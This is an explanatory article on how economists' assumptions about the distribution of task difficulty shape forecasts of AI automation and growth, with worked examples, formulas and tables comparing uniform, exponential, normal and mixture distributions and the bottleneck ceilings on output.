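# Task-difficulty distributions and the pace of automation in models of AI-driven growth

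## What does it mean to assume a distribution of task difficulty?

Economists who model AI's effect on growth mostly treat the economy as a list of tasks. A task is a unit of work that a person does today and a machine may do later, such as adding up figures or advising a worried client against a bad decision. As AI improves, machines do more of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and output rises.

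To get a forecast from this picture, the modeller first estimates what fraction of tasks machines can do, given how good AI is at some date, and then estimates how much the economy produces, given that fraction and the supply of machines and workers. Economists have a standard formula for the second step. The first is shakier, because nobody has a list of every task in the economy with the level of AI that each one needs. Modellers therefore assume how difficulty is spread across tasks, and much of what they conclude about the pace of automation follows from that assumption.

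### Ten tasks in one office

Suppose an accounting office's work consists of ten tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. The numbers are invented and the unit is arbitrary.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Adding up figures | 1 |
| Filing receipts | 2 |
| Matching invoices to orders | 3 |
| Writing routine letters | 5 |
| Filling in a simple tax return | 8 |
| Answering clients' questions | 20 |
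| Spotting fraud | 50 |
| Planning a client's finances | 100 |
| Negotiating with a tax inspector | 1,000 |
| Steadying a client who faces ruin | 100,000 |

Task difficulty is the level of AI capability needed before a machine can do the task. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call it complexity and prefer to measure it in computation, the measure used in the table. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform every task people can. Difficulty for machines can be very different from difficulty for people. A basic computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions of operations. Walking over rough ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a great deal of computation.

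The capability frontier is the difficulty of the hardest task that machines can do at a given date, and the automation share is the fraction of tasks that the frontier has reached. With the frontier at 10, machines can do the first five tasks, so the automation share is 50%. A tenfold improvement, to 100, raises the share to 80%. Another, to 1,000, adds only the tax inspector and raises it to 90%. The next, to 10,000, adds no tasks, and the one after that, to 100,000, adds the last task and raises the share to 100%.

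Economists write this relationship as a cumulative distribution function, Φ(I), which gives the share of tasks whose difficulty is at or below the frontier I. In the office, Φ(10) = 0.5 and Φ(1,000) = 0.9. Assuming a distribution of task difficulty means choosing Φ for the whole economy, including difficulty levels the frontier has not reached yet.

Watching the frontier advance does not show how difficult the unreached tasks are. Suppose a second office has the same first nine tasks, but its last one has a difficulty of 2,000 instead of 100,000. An observer who had watched the frontier climb from 10 to 1,000 could not tell the two offices apart. If the frontier continues to move up tenfold every three years, machines will reach the last task after about one year in the second office and six years in the first.

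The list of tasks also has to stay fixed, or Φ would change as the frontier moved along it. Korinek and Suh address this by dividing work into pieces much smaller than those in a job description. On their account, even a seemingly new task like prompt engineering consists of old ones: deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the reply, and judging whether to try again. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also fixes the set of tasks and lets the methods change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor that steers by satellite.

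Other economists give new tasks a large role. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), new, more complex tasks continually replace the oldest ones. They attribute about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2007 to the faster growth of occupations with new job titles. This is decent evidence that jobs change, but it doesn't settle whether the small tasks that make up those jobs are new, which is what matters for a fixed Φ. It is hard to see what data could settle that.

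### From the automation share to output

The standard formula for combining tasks has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Take the quantity produced of each task, raise it to a power, average over all the tasks, then undo the power:

$$Y = A\left[\int y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\, d\Phi(i)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here Y is total output, y(i) is the amount done of a task with difficulty i, and A is a general level of productivity. The integral with dΦ(i) averages over tasks, weighting each level of difficulty by how many tasks it has. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

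When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, at σ = 0.5 the formula becomes a harmonic mean. If the office starts with ten workers, one on each task and each producing one unit, output is 1. If machines then produce unlimited amounts of nine tasks while one person continues to do the tenth, output rises only to 10. Moving all ten workers to the last task raises output to 100, but it can go no higher without more work on that task. With σ at 1 or above, there would be no ceiling. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

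Economists call a task a bottleneck or "weak link" when its scarcity limits total output. How much the last few bottlenecks slow growth depends on the shape of the difficulty distribution Φ among the hardest tasks.

To see where the automation share enters, suppose that machines and workers are equally productive at any task both can do. Firms spread the capital stock K evenly over the automated tasks and the labour force L evenly over the rest, so each automated task gets K/Φ(I) and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ(I)). The formula then collapses to

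$$Y = A\left[\Phi(I)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\Phi(I))^{\frac{1}{\sigma}} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Automating a larger share of tasks spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates workers on fewer. This raises output as long as there are more machines per automated task than workers per remaining task. In Korinek and Suh's model, once the share passes K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, people work alongside machines on tasks that either could do, and further automation doesn't raise output until someone builds more capital. With equal amounts of capital and labour, going from no automation to full automation only doubles output. With ten times as much capital as labour, it multiplies output by eleven. Output therefore depends on the capital stock as well as the automation share, and a very capable AI raises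 output less than one might expect in an economy with few machines to run it on.

### Where the assumption came from

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace task models to a 1961 paper by Champernowne. Growth economists built on the version in Zeira (1998), *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, in which machines replace workers one task at a time within a full model of a growing economy.

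In the simplest form of Zeira's model, σ equals 1 and output is $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, where α reflects the share of tasks that machines do. If A grows at rate g, output per worker grows at g/(1 − α) in the long run, because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output further. If g is 1% a year, output per worker grows 1.5% a year with a third of tasks automated, 2% with half, and 10% with nine tenths.

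This result fits history poorly. It implies that growth and the share of income going to owners of capital should both have risen, because machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. But in the twentieth-century United States, both were roughly stable.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), got around the problem by setting σ below 1 and choosing a particular path for automation. In each period, machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks still left to people. Writing β for the automation share,

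$$\dot{\beta} = \theta(1-\beta)$$

If machines take over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, starting from none, they perform 65% of all tasks after ten years, 88% after twenty and 99.5% after fifty, but never all of them.

Under this rule the labour force crowds into an exponentially shrinking set of tasks, which has the same effect as making every worker more productive at a steady rate of θ/(1 − σ). With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% growth. In the authors' simulation the automation share goes to 100% in the limit while capital's share of income settles at about a third, since the tasks left to people are scarce and therefore expensive. (This is also a warning about units. A share of tasks counted one by one can be close to 100% when the same tasks make up a third of the economy by value.)

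The steady growth requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues chose the rule for its convenient properties and did not derive it from anything about AI. They acknowledged that "currently we do not have adequate knowledge on how to make these assumptions" about what governs the pace of automation.

Korinek and Suh replace the assumed path of automation with an assumed distribution of task difficulty. The frontier I grows exponentially, in line with computing power, and Φ(I) is the share of tasks automated. The pace of automation then depends on how fast the frontier moves and how many tasks lie just ahead of it. Researchers can check the frontier's speed against data, at least roughly. Korinek and Suh cite estimates that the computing power behind leading AI systems had been doubling about every six months. They have no comparable estimates for Φ. They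 try several shapes, and full automation arrives within five years, within twenty, or never, depending on the shape.

One of those shapes, the Pareto distribution, reproduces the constant-fraction rule exactly. Conversely, anyone who assumes that capability grows exponentially and that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year has implicitly assumed a Pareto distribution of difficulty. Modellers who specify a path for automation directly also implicitly assume a distribution, as long as capability drives automation.

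### What AI can do, what pays, and what firms have handed over

The "automated" share of tasks can mean the share machines can do, the share they can do more cheaply than people, or the share already handed over to them. Suppose the frontier in the accounting office stands at 100, so that machines can do eight of the ten tasks. If only six of those eight are cheaper by machine, and the office has so far handed over three, the automation share is 80%, 60% or 30%, depending on the definition. Φ(I) is the share machines can do, which here is 80%.

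Cost was part of these models from the start. One of Zeira's two main results was that producers adopt labour-saving machines only where productivity, and with it wages, is high enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo explicitly separate cost from feasibility, using I for the last task that machines can feasibly do and Ĩ for the task at which a machine and a worker cost the same. Machines do every task up to whichever comes first, I* = min{I, Ĩ}. When cost is the tighter limit, raising I changes neither output nor wages in their model. An AI advance that raised scores on every benchmark would then have no effect on the economy until machines became cheaper or workers more expensive.

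Jones and Tonetti go further and drop the single ranking. In their model, a firm uses a machine wherever capital produces more output per dollar than labour. Both productivities can vary by task, so the automated tasks may lie in several separate stretches of the list. A one-dimensional frontier is therefore a simplification, and probably a strong one.

Korinek and Suh, by contrast, assume that machines are equally productive at every task they can perform, so a task's difficulty determines whether a machine can do it but not what the machine costs to run. Aghion and colleagues note in a footnote that they need a condition to ensure that firms use capital for the tasks it can perform, and they assume that it holds.

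In practice, there can be a wide gap between the tasks AI can do and those worth automating. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which visual tasks would be worth automating given the cost of the system. Those tasks accounted for about 23% of the wages paid for vision work, according to *Rethinking AI's impact*, a summary from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory involved. The figure is nearly three years old and covers a single technology, so it is more useful as evidence of a gap than as a current estimate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds the same split between occupations. Automating airport security screeners' work is both feasible and profitable, while zoologists' work is not an attractive target, even where it is highly visual, because it varies too much and relies too heavily on tacit knowledge.

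Usage logs provide the best numbers on what firms and workers have handed over to AI. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI company Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks for which people were using Anthropic's model Claude at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical share was 94% and the observed share was 33%.

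Neither number measures the automation share Φ(I). The 94% counts tasks that a language model could make at least twice as fast, a much weaker test than doing them unaided, and it relies on ratings from early 2023. The 33% excludes all competing products. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to come from measurement alone, and Massenkoff and McCrory explain it by legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, the ratings put authorising drug refills at a pharmacy fully within reach of a language model, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen Claude do it.

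## How does growing AI capability become a rising share of automated tasks?

Suppose economists agreed on exactly how fast the capability frontier will advance. They could still disagree by a century about when machines will be able to do 99% of tasks, because the date also depends on the difficulty distribution Φ. (An "automated" task here is still one that machines can do.)

### Why models use the logarithm of capability

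Computing power grows exponentially, so a frontier that goes from 10 to 100 in one year will, at the same pace, go from 100 to 1,000 in the next. Korinek and Suh write the frontier as $I = I_0e^{gt}$, so its logarithm, $\log I_0 + gt$, rises linearly with time. Let x be the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) the frontier has gained since some starting date. If it gains one a year, x is also the number of years that have passed, and a chart of Φ against x also shows automation over time.

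The other reason for using logarithms is that exponentially growing computing power automates work gradually only if task difficulty varies by orders of magnitude. Suppose difficulties ran evenly from 0 to 10 billion on the raw scale, while the frontier started at 1 and grew tenfold a year. Machines could do 1% of tasks after eight years, 10% after nine and 100% after ten, so nine tenths of all tasks would be automated in the final year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and growth, treats such a spread as a condition for slow automation, with some tasks easy enough to automate early and others requiring many orders of magnitude more resources. The invented accounting office meets this condition, with difficulties from 1 to 100,000. Drawing the chart on a logarithmic scale doesn't show that the real economy meets it too, which is an empirical question.

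On this scale, write Φ(x) for the share of tasks that machines can do once the frontier has gained x orders of magnitude, and φ(x) for the density, meaning the share of all tasks per order of magnitude at that point. The hazard rate divides the density by the share of tasks still left to people:

$$h(x) = \frac{\varphi(x)}{1-\Phi(x)}$$

For example, if half of all tasks remain unautomated and the density is 10% of all tasks per order of magnitude, the hazard rate is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 per order of magnitude. If the frontier advances by a tenth of an order of magnitude, about 2% of the remaining tasks are automated. Multiplying the hazard rate by the frontier's speed, in orders of magnitude a year, gives the annual rate at which the share of tasks remaining shrinks.

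Demographers use the same ratio for mortality. Few people die at 105 because few reach that age, but those who do face a very high risk of death. Likewise, machines take over few tasks late in the process under almost any distribution, because few are left. The hazard rate measures how quickly machines take over those that remain. If machines can do none of the tasks at the start, then $1-\Phi(x) = \exp\left(-\int_0^x h(u)\,du\right)$, so choosing a hazard rate at every x amounts to choosing a distribution.

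### Four shapes

The simplest assumption is that every order of magnitude holds the same number of tasks. If X orders of magnitude separate the starting frontier from the hardest task, then Φ(x) = x/X. The automation share rises linearly to 100%, so the last 1% of tasks takes no longer to automate than any other 1%. The hazard rate is 1/(X − x). With X = 10, it starts at 0.1, reaches 1 when one order of magnitude remains, and then grows without limit.

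Modellers like this shape because it needs few numbers. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and growth, uses a straight line of this kind to keep the model tractable, and users can substitute another function. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates the computing power needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a shorter post on the same framework, interpolates between those two points.

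Korinek and Suh treat the straight line as the β = 1 case of a general bounded formula, $\Phi(x) = 1-(1-x/X)^{\beta}$. Raising β to 2 makes more of the tasks easy. With X = 10, machines can then do half of all tasks after 2.9 orders of magnitude instead of 5, but they need 9 to reach 99%. The hazard rate, β/(X − x), goes to infinity as x approaches X for any positive β.

*Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) argues that the tasks people can do must have some maximum complexity, because the brain is a computing device with biological limits. This is a decent reason to think that a maximum exists, but it gives little help in locating it, since a machine may need far more computation than a brain does for the same task. The argument also doesn't show how tasks are distributed below the maximum.

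Korinek contrasts this with the experience since the Industrial Revolution, in which machines took over simple tasks and people moved on to more complex ones, with no apparent limit. The usual model of that pattern is an exponential distribution in the logarithm of task difficulty, $\Phi(x) = 1-e^{-\lambda x}$. Its hazard rate is λ at every level of difficulty, so each order of magnitude automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. If the frontier also moves at a steady speed g, the share of tasks not yet automated shrinks at a constant rate of λg a year. Aghion and colleagues assumed this rule, with θ = λg.

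On the raw scale this is the Pareto distribution, since the share of tasks still to be automated equals $I^{-\lambda/\ln 10}$ when the starting frontier is 1. If machines reach half of all tasks after five orders of magnitude, the exponent is only about 0.06. The distribution's tail is then so thick that average task difficulty is infinite.

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) describes Jones's century of data as showing an exponential decay of this kind. But Bayesian Investor rejects Jones's forecast, expecting growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, and attributes the disagreement to different views of how general-purpose AI will be. If AI is much more general than tractors or spreadsheets, a hazard rate that held for those technologies may not hold for AI.

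Bounded and unbounded distributions can give similar paths of automation. As X and β grow in proportion, the bounded formula approaches the exponential one. With X = 100 and β = 13.9, machines reach 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks after 4.9, 15.3 and 28.3 orders of magnitude. An exponential distribution with a median of 5 gives 5, 16.6 and 33.2. Only the bounded distribution has a hardest task, but people would probably not notice the difference while the first 90% of tasks were being automated.

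A bell shape would arise if a task's difficulty were the product of many independent factors, such as the length of the task, the precision it demands and the amount of context it requires. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards the normal distribution. In that case

$$\Phi(x) = N\left(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right)$$

where N is the standard normal cumulative distribution, μ is the average difficulty in orders of magnitude and s is the standard deviation. The automation share follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a slow finish. The hazard rate rises all the way, and far beyond the average it is roughly (x − μ)/s². There is no date of full automation, but the tail thins out much faster than an exponential one. (Independence is a strong assumption here. Long tasks also tend to need more context.)

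Finally, most tasks may belong to one distribution and a small minority to a much longer one. Korinek and Suh combine their bounded and exponential formulas with a weight ω:

$$\Phi(x) = \omega\left[1-\left(1-\frac{x}{X}\right)^{\beta}\right] + (1-\omega)\left[1-e^{-\lambda x}\right]$$

Once the frontier passes X, the first bracket stays at 1 because no ordinary tasks remain to be automated. The mixture includes a long tail because law or custom might keep some tasks with people even after AI has become very capable. The hazard rate in such a mixture can rise for years and then fall sharply when only the long tail remains.

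### One frontier, four timetables

To compare the four shapes, suppose the frontier gains one order of magnitude a year. The uniform distribution runs from 0 to 10 orders of magnitude, the exponential has a median of 5, and the normal has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The mixture puts 90% of tasks in the same uniform distribution and 10% in an exponential one with a mean of 50. These numbers are invented, and were chosen so that machines can do half of all tasks at about the same time in all four cases.

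| Distribution in the logarithm | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Years to 99% | Hazard rate at 50% | Hazard rate at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5 | 9 | 9.9 | 0.20 | 10 |
| Exponential | 5 | 16.6 | 33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Normal | 5 | 8.2 | 10.8 | 0.32 | 1.07 |
| Mixture | 5.4 | 9.8 | 115 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The exponential dates follow from the unautomated share halving every five years. It takes 3.3 halvings to automate 90% of tasks and 6.6 to automate 99%. In the mixture, all the uniform tasks are automated by year 10, and the share left to people is then $0.1e^{-x/50}$, which falls to 1% when $x = 50\ln 10$, or about 115. The hazard rate drops from 1.12 just before year 10 to 0.02 just after it, even though the frontier's speed doesn't change.

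Which shape is faster depends on the milestone. The mixture reaches 90% almost seven years before the exponential, then takes 82 years longer to reach 99%. A forecaster concerned with how many people will need to change what they do at work might reasonably focus on the 90% column. The 99% column can matter more where every task is essential.

Now consider what an observer would see along the way:

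| Automation share after | Uniform | Exponential | Normal | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 13% | 5% | 9% |
| 2 years | 20% | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| 3 years | 30% | 34% | 21% | 28% |
| 4 years | 40% | 43% | 34% | 37% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 10 years | 100% | 75% | 98% | 92% |
| 20 years | 100% | 94% | 100% | 93% |

For the first five years, the uniform, exponential and mixture paths stay within about six percentage points of one another. The normal path looks more distinctive because it starts slowly, but this is partly because the other parameters are fixed. A uniform distribution running from 1.9 to 8.1 orders of magnitude stays within about three points of the normal path from year 3 to year 7. Real measurements of automation are much less precise than that, because the measured share can change by tens of points depending on the definition, as the gap between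 theoretical and observed use of language models showed.

An observer also wouldn't know the parameters in advance, which makes the problem worse. If the uniform part of the mixture is shortened from 10 orders of magnitude to 9.2, with everything else unchanged, the mixture stays within about a third of a percentage point of the pure uniform path for the first nine years. The pure uniform path reaches 99% less than a year later, while the mixture still takes until year 115.

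Telling these two apart in year 9 would require testing more than 30,000 randomly chosen tasks and judging without error which ones machines can do. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, contains only about 18,000 task statements (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*). A good fit to the early years is therefore very weak evidence about the hard tail, and a modeller needs some information about the hardest tasks themselves to narrow it down.

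### Changing the frontier's speed

If the frontier moves at a constant g orders of magnitude a year, it reaches difficulty x after x/g years. Halving the speed doubles every time in the table, so the mixture reaches 50% after 11 years, 90% after 20 and 99% after 230. Davidson uses the same division for a first estimate. His best guess is that going from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. At half an order of magnitude a year, that takes eight years.

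If the frontier moves at a constant speed, changing that speed multiplies the time needed to reach every level of automation by the same factor. Reaching 99% therefore always takes about twice as long as reaching 50% under the uniform distribution, and about 21 times as long under the mixture. We can't tell which ratio is right by estimating the frontier's speed, however accurately.

If the frontier accelerates, the latest dates move forward the most. If its speed starts at one order of magnitude a year and doubles every decade, the uniform path reaches 99% after 7.5 years instead of 9.9, the exponential after 17 instead of 33, and the mixture after 32 instead of 115. The frontier could also slow down. In Davidson's simple calculation, which leaves out AI's own contribution to research, growth slows from about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year to 0.4 once developers can no longer raise the fraction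 of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run. Including AI's contribution would increase the frontier's speed. It would also make that speed depend on the shape of the task-difficulty distribution, because the number of tasks that machines reach early would affect how soon they reach the rest.

The far end of these distributions can't be taken too literally. GATE caps the usable computing power on Earth at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, the most that today's type of chip could theoretically deliver with 1% of the solar energy the planet receives. More hardware can't supply 115 orders of magnitude, and better algorithms probably wouldn't make up the difference. A tail that long makes more sense as a stand-in for other obstacles, such as the laws and customs that Korinek and Suh have in mind. But if the hardest tasks are off limits for those reasons, rather than because they need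 more capability, their automation dates don't rescale with the frontier's speed, since doubling the growth of computing power doesn't make a legislature allow machine judges sooner.

### Counting tasks or counting wages

All the shares so far give each task the same weight, so a task that occupies a million people counts for no more than one that occupies a hundred. The alternative is to weight tasks by what employers pay for them. If w(u) is the average wage bill of a task at difficulty u, the weighted share is

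$$\Phi_w(x) = \frac{\int_{u\le x} w(u)\,\varphi(u)\,du}{\int w(u)\,\varphi(u)\,du}$$

When pay is unrelated to difficulty, w is constant and the two shares are equal. Otherwise they can differ a lot, because wages are concentrated in a small share of tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi divided the hours and pay of US occupations among 8,491 tasks, using survey answers about how often workers perform each one. The top 1% of tasks accounted for 18.3% of labour and 22.6% of the wage bill, and the top 10% accounted for 61.0% and 66.3%.

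They then applied existing ratings of which tasks language models could speed up. Tasks that could take at most half as long with a model built into other software made up 42% of labour hours but 51% of wages. Tasks with no such potential, mostly manual ones, made up 43% of labour hours and 34% of wages. Simply weighting tasks by pay instead of hours therefore changes each share by nine percentage points, with no change in what the AI can do.

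These figures are again potential time savings, not automation shares, and the weights are rough. Bouquet and Sheffi had no data on how long each task takes and assumed that every task occurrence within an occupation takes the same time. They also divided each occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to hours, so an hour a lawyer spends filing counts as much as an hour spent giving advice. If the hardest parts of a job are the reason it pays well, this method gives them too little weight.

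*Long Tails, Automation and Labor* (2023) gives a formula for converting the share of tasks automated into the share of output automated. Tasks are ranked from the largest economic output to the smallest, and the top fraction r produces $r^n$ of all output. With n = 0.5, automating the top quarter of tasks automates half of output. Bouquet and Sheffi's numbers don't fit a single n well, since their top 1% of tasks implies an n of 0.32 and their top 10% implies 0.18. The comparison is loose, though, because they measure wages rather than output. A more basic problem is that machines automate the largest tasks first in this formula, but the easiest tasks first under Φ.

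The weights matter most when the hardest tasks account for much of the value. If the 10% of tasks in the mixture's long tail earn 30% of wages, machines still reach 90% of tasks after 9.8 years, but they take 55 years to reach 90% of tasks weighted by wages and 170 years to reach 99%. Taking "90% automated" in year 10 to mean 90% of the wage bill would therefore be 45 years too early.

Wage weights also need a base year. Davidson uses each task's economic value in 2020, which keeps the measure tied to a fixed set of tasks. If the weights followed current prices, they would shift towards the tasks people still do. The automated share by value could then stay constant for decades even as machines took over more tasks, as in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues.

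## Why does a long tail of hard tasks delay growth?

Unlimited machines can't raise output indefinitely while people still have to do some essential tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model, the share of tasks automated determines how much output the remaining tasks allow. When there are few tasks near the automation frontier, advancing it barely raises that limit, even though machines may already do more than 90% of tasks.

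### The ceiling on output

With capital K spread evenly over the automated share of tasks, Φ, and labour L over the rest, output in Korinek and Suh's model is

$$Y = A\left[\Phi\left(\frac{K}{\Phi}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\Phi)\left(\frac{L}{1-\Phi}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

as long as capital is plentiful enough to keep labour scarce. Now let K grow without limit. When σ is below 1, the exponent on K is negative, so the capital term shrinks to zero and leaves

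$$Y_{\max} = A\,L\,(1-\Phi)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

This ceiling follows from the model, though Korinek and Suh don't state it for output. They derive the same expression, without L, for the highest wage that unlimited capital could bring. The two expressions match because workers earn all the income in that limit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a very similar production function and also finds that more capital can raise output only up to a bound when the elasticity is below one.

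At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so halving the share of tasks left to people quadruples the ceiling. The table sets A and L to 1. Its last column assumes that workers who lose their tasks to machines can't switch to other tasks.

| Automation share | Output with K = 1,000 | Ceiling with unlimited capital | Ceiling if displaced workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4 | 2 |
| 80% | 24.6 | 25 | 5 |
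| 90% | 92.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 926 | 10,000 | 100 |

When 80% of tasks are automated, the economy already produces 98% of what it could with unlimited machines. Building more machines would therefore barely raise output, while automating another tenth of all tasks would nearly quadruple it. When 99% are automated, output is less than a tenth of what unlimited machines would allow, and the economy is short of capital.

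Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 61% of tasks automated and workers earning 66% of income. With those values, output could rise at most about 52% above its initial level, even if firms had unlimited machines for the tasks already automated.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With 90% of tasks automated, it is about 18 at σ = 0.2, 100 at σ = 0.5 and 100,000 at σ = 0.8. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) also uses 0.5. The paper traces this value to an estimate of substitution between three broad groups of occupations, and notes that other estimates fall on both sides of 1. This is weak evidence for a value meant to describe substitution between small tasks.

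In an analysis of what would happen if AI automated all remote work, Epoch AI considers 0.5 a pessimistic lower bound for σ. Its main evidence comes from the pandemic, when roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Fitting the production function to such data gives a σ of about 13, a figure Epoch AI itself says to take with a huge grain of salt. Another reason I would put little weight on it is that most of these workers kept doing the same tasks, just from home.

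Evidence that accountants can work from home doesn't show that extra accounting can replace nursing. Epoch AI also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between skilled and unskilled workers, most of them between 1 and 3. But skilled workers can often do unskilled workers' tasks, which probably raises those estimates even where the tasks are complements. A σ below 1 still looks more plausible for narrow tasks, though the case for exactly 0.5 is weak.

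A single σ also makes every task essential. Restrepo (2025) instead separates bottleneck work, which is necessary for unhindered growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In this model, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands, while people may keep doing some supplementary work forever without holding back output. If that is right, a long tail of hard tasks delays growth only to the extent that those tasks are bottlenecks. Calming a client who faces ruin may be extremely hard to automate, but an economy that did less of it could probably still grow.

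### Where displaced workers go

Part of the rise in the ceiling comes from people crowding into the tasks that machines can't do. Suppose they can't move. If workers start out spread evenly over all tasks, each remaining task keeps the labour it began with, and the ceiling becomes

$$Y_{\max} = A\,L\,(1-\Phi)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The exponent is lower by exactly 1, because free movement would have put 1/(1 − Φ) times as many workers on each remaining task, or 100 times as many with 99% of tasks automated. When σ is close to zero, the new exponent is also close to zero, and automation adds almost nothing to output. Machines replace people on the automated tasks, and the remaining tasks continue at their old level.

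Partial movement is much better than none. If a fraction m of displaced workers find their way to the remaining tasks, the labour available there is L(1 − Φ + mΦ), and the ceiling is

$$Y_{\max} = A\,L\,(1-\Phi+m\Phi)\,(1-\Phi)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With 99% of tasks automated and σ = 0.5, this gives a ceiling of 100 if no displaced workers move, 1,090 if one in ten does, and 5,050 if half do. So the very low ceilings in the table's last column apply only if almost no displaced workers move.

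In Epoch AI's analysis, automating the 34% of US job tasks it classifies as remote about doubles GDP at σ = 0.5, assuming half of the displaced workers switch to other tasks. The formula gives a similar factor of 1.9, compared with 1.5 if none of them switched and 2.3 if all did. Worker mobility matters only moderately at that automation share, but far more near full automation.

Workers may fail to move to harder tasks because they can't do them. Korinek and Suh consider an extension in which each worker can do tasks only up to a personal skill limit. Workers whose limit lies below the frontier compete with machines and earn what a unit of capital earns. The others can do any of the remaining tasks and share the gains from their scarcity. Korinek and Suh assume that the share of workers below the frontier never exceeds the share of tasks below it. In the extreme case, the two shares are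 always equal. The labour available for the remaining tasks then shrinks as fast as the tasks do, and the ceiling is the same as if nobody could move.

Even people with the right skills need time to change jobs. Korinek and colleagues model US workers in two groups: cognitive occupations, which AI affects directly, and all others. Displaced cognitive workers have to search for jobs, mostly in the other group. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Pay in the other occupations is then 34% higher than it would be without AI, cognitive pay is 11.5% lower, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The pay gap draws people towards work AI can't do, but unemployment during the move is part of what the economy loses. The scenario probably understates the loss, because in the model a software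 engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to any of the scenarios.

### How fast the ceiling rises

For growth, the speed at which the ceiling rises matters more than its height. With A and L constant and workers free to move, taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\dot{Y}_{\max}}{Y_{\max}} = \frac{1}{1-\sigma}\cdot\frac{\dot{\Phi}}{1-\Phi} = \frac{h(x)\,g}{1-\sigma}$$

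where h(x) is the hazard rate per order of magnitude and g is the frontier's speed in orders of magnitude a year. This is again a derivation from the model. The steady growth rate of θ/(1 − σ) that Aghion and colleagues obtained is the special case with a constant hazard rate. If general productivity A is also growing, its growth rate adds to the total.

The next table applies the rule to the four invented distributions from the previous section, with σ = 0.5 and a frontier that gains one order of magnitude a year. The rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 40% a year means an increase of 49% over the year.

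| Distribution | Ceiling growth, year 5 | Year 9 | Year 15 | Ceiling in year 20 (A = L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 40% | 200% | No ceiling | None |
| Exponential | 28% | 28% | 28% | 256 |
| Normal | 64% | 162% | 338% | About 10¹⁸ |
| Mixture | 34% | 106% | 4% | 223 |

The exponential row shows why the hazard rate is the right measure. The ceiling rises equally fast in years 1 and 15 because the hazard rate is the same, even though the rate at which machines take over tasks falls from about 12% of all tasks a year to less than 2%. A chart of the automation share would show only this slowdown.

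In the mixture, the ceiling's growth rate climbs to 224% a year just before year 10, then drops to 4% once the last ordinary tasks are automated. After that, the ceiling takes 58 years to rise another tenfold, compared with eight under the exponential distribution. The mixture's ceiling is more than nine times as high as the exponential one in year 10, but the exponential one overtakes it in year 19. If workers couldn't move between tasks, all the growth rates in the table would halve, and the ceiling would grow only 2% a year in the mixture's tail.

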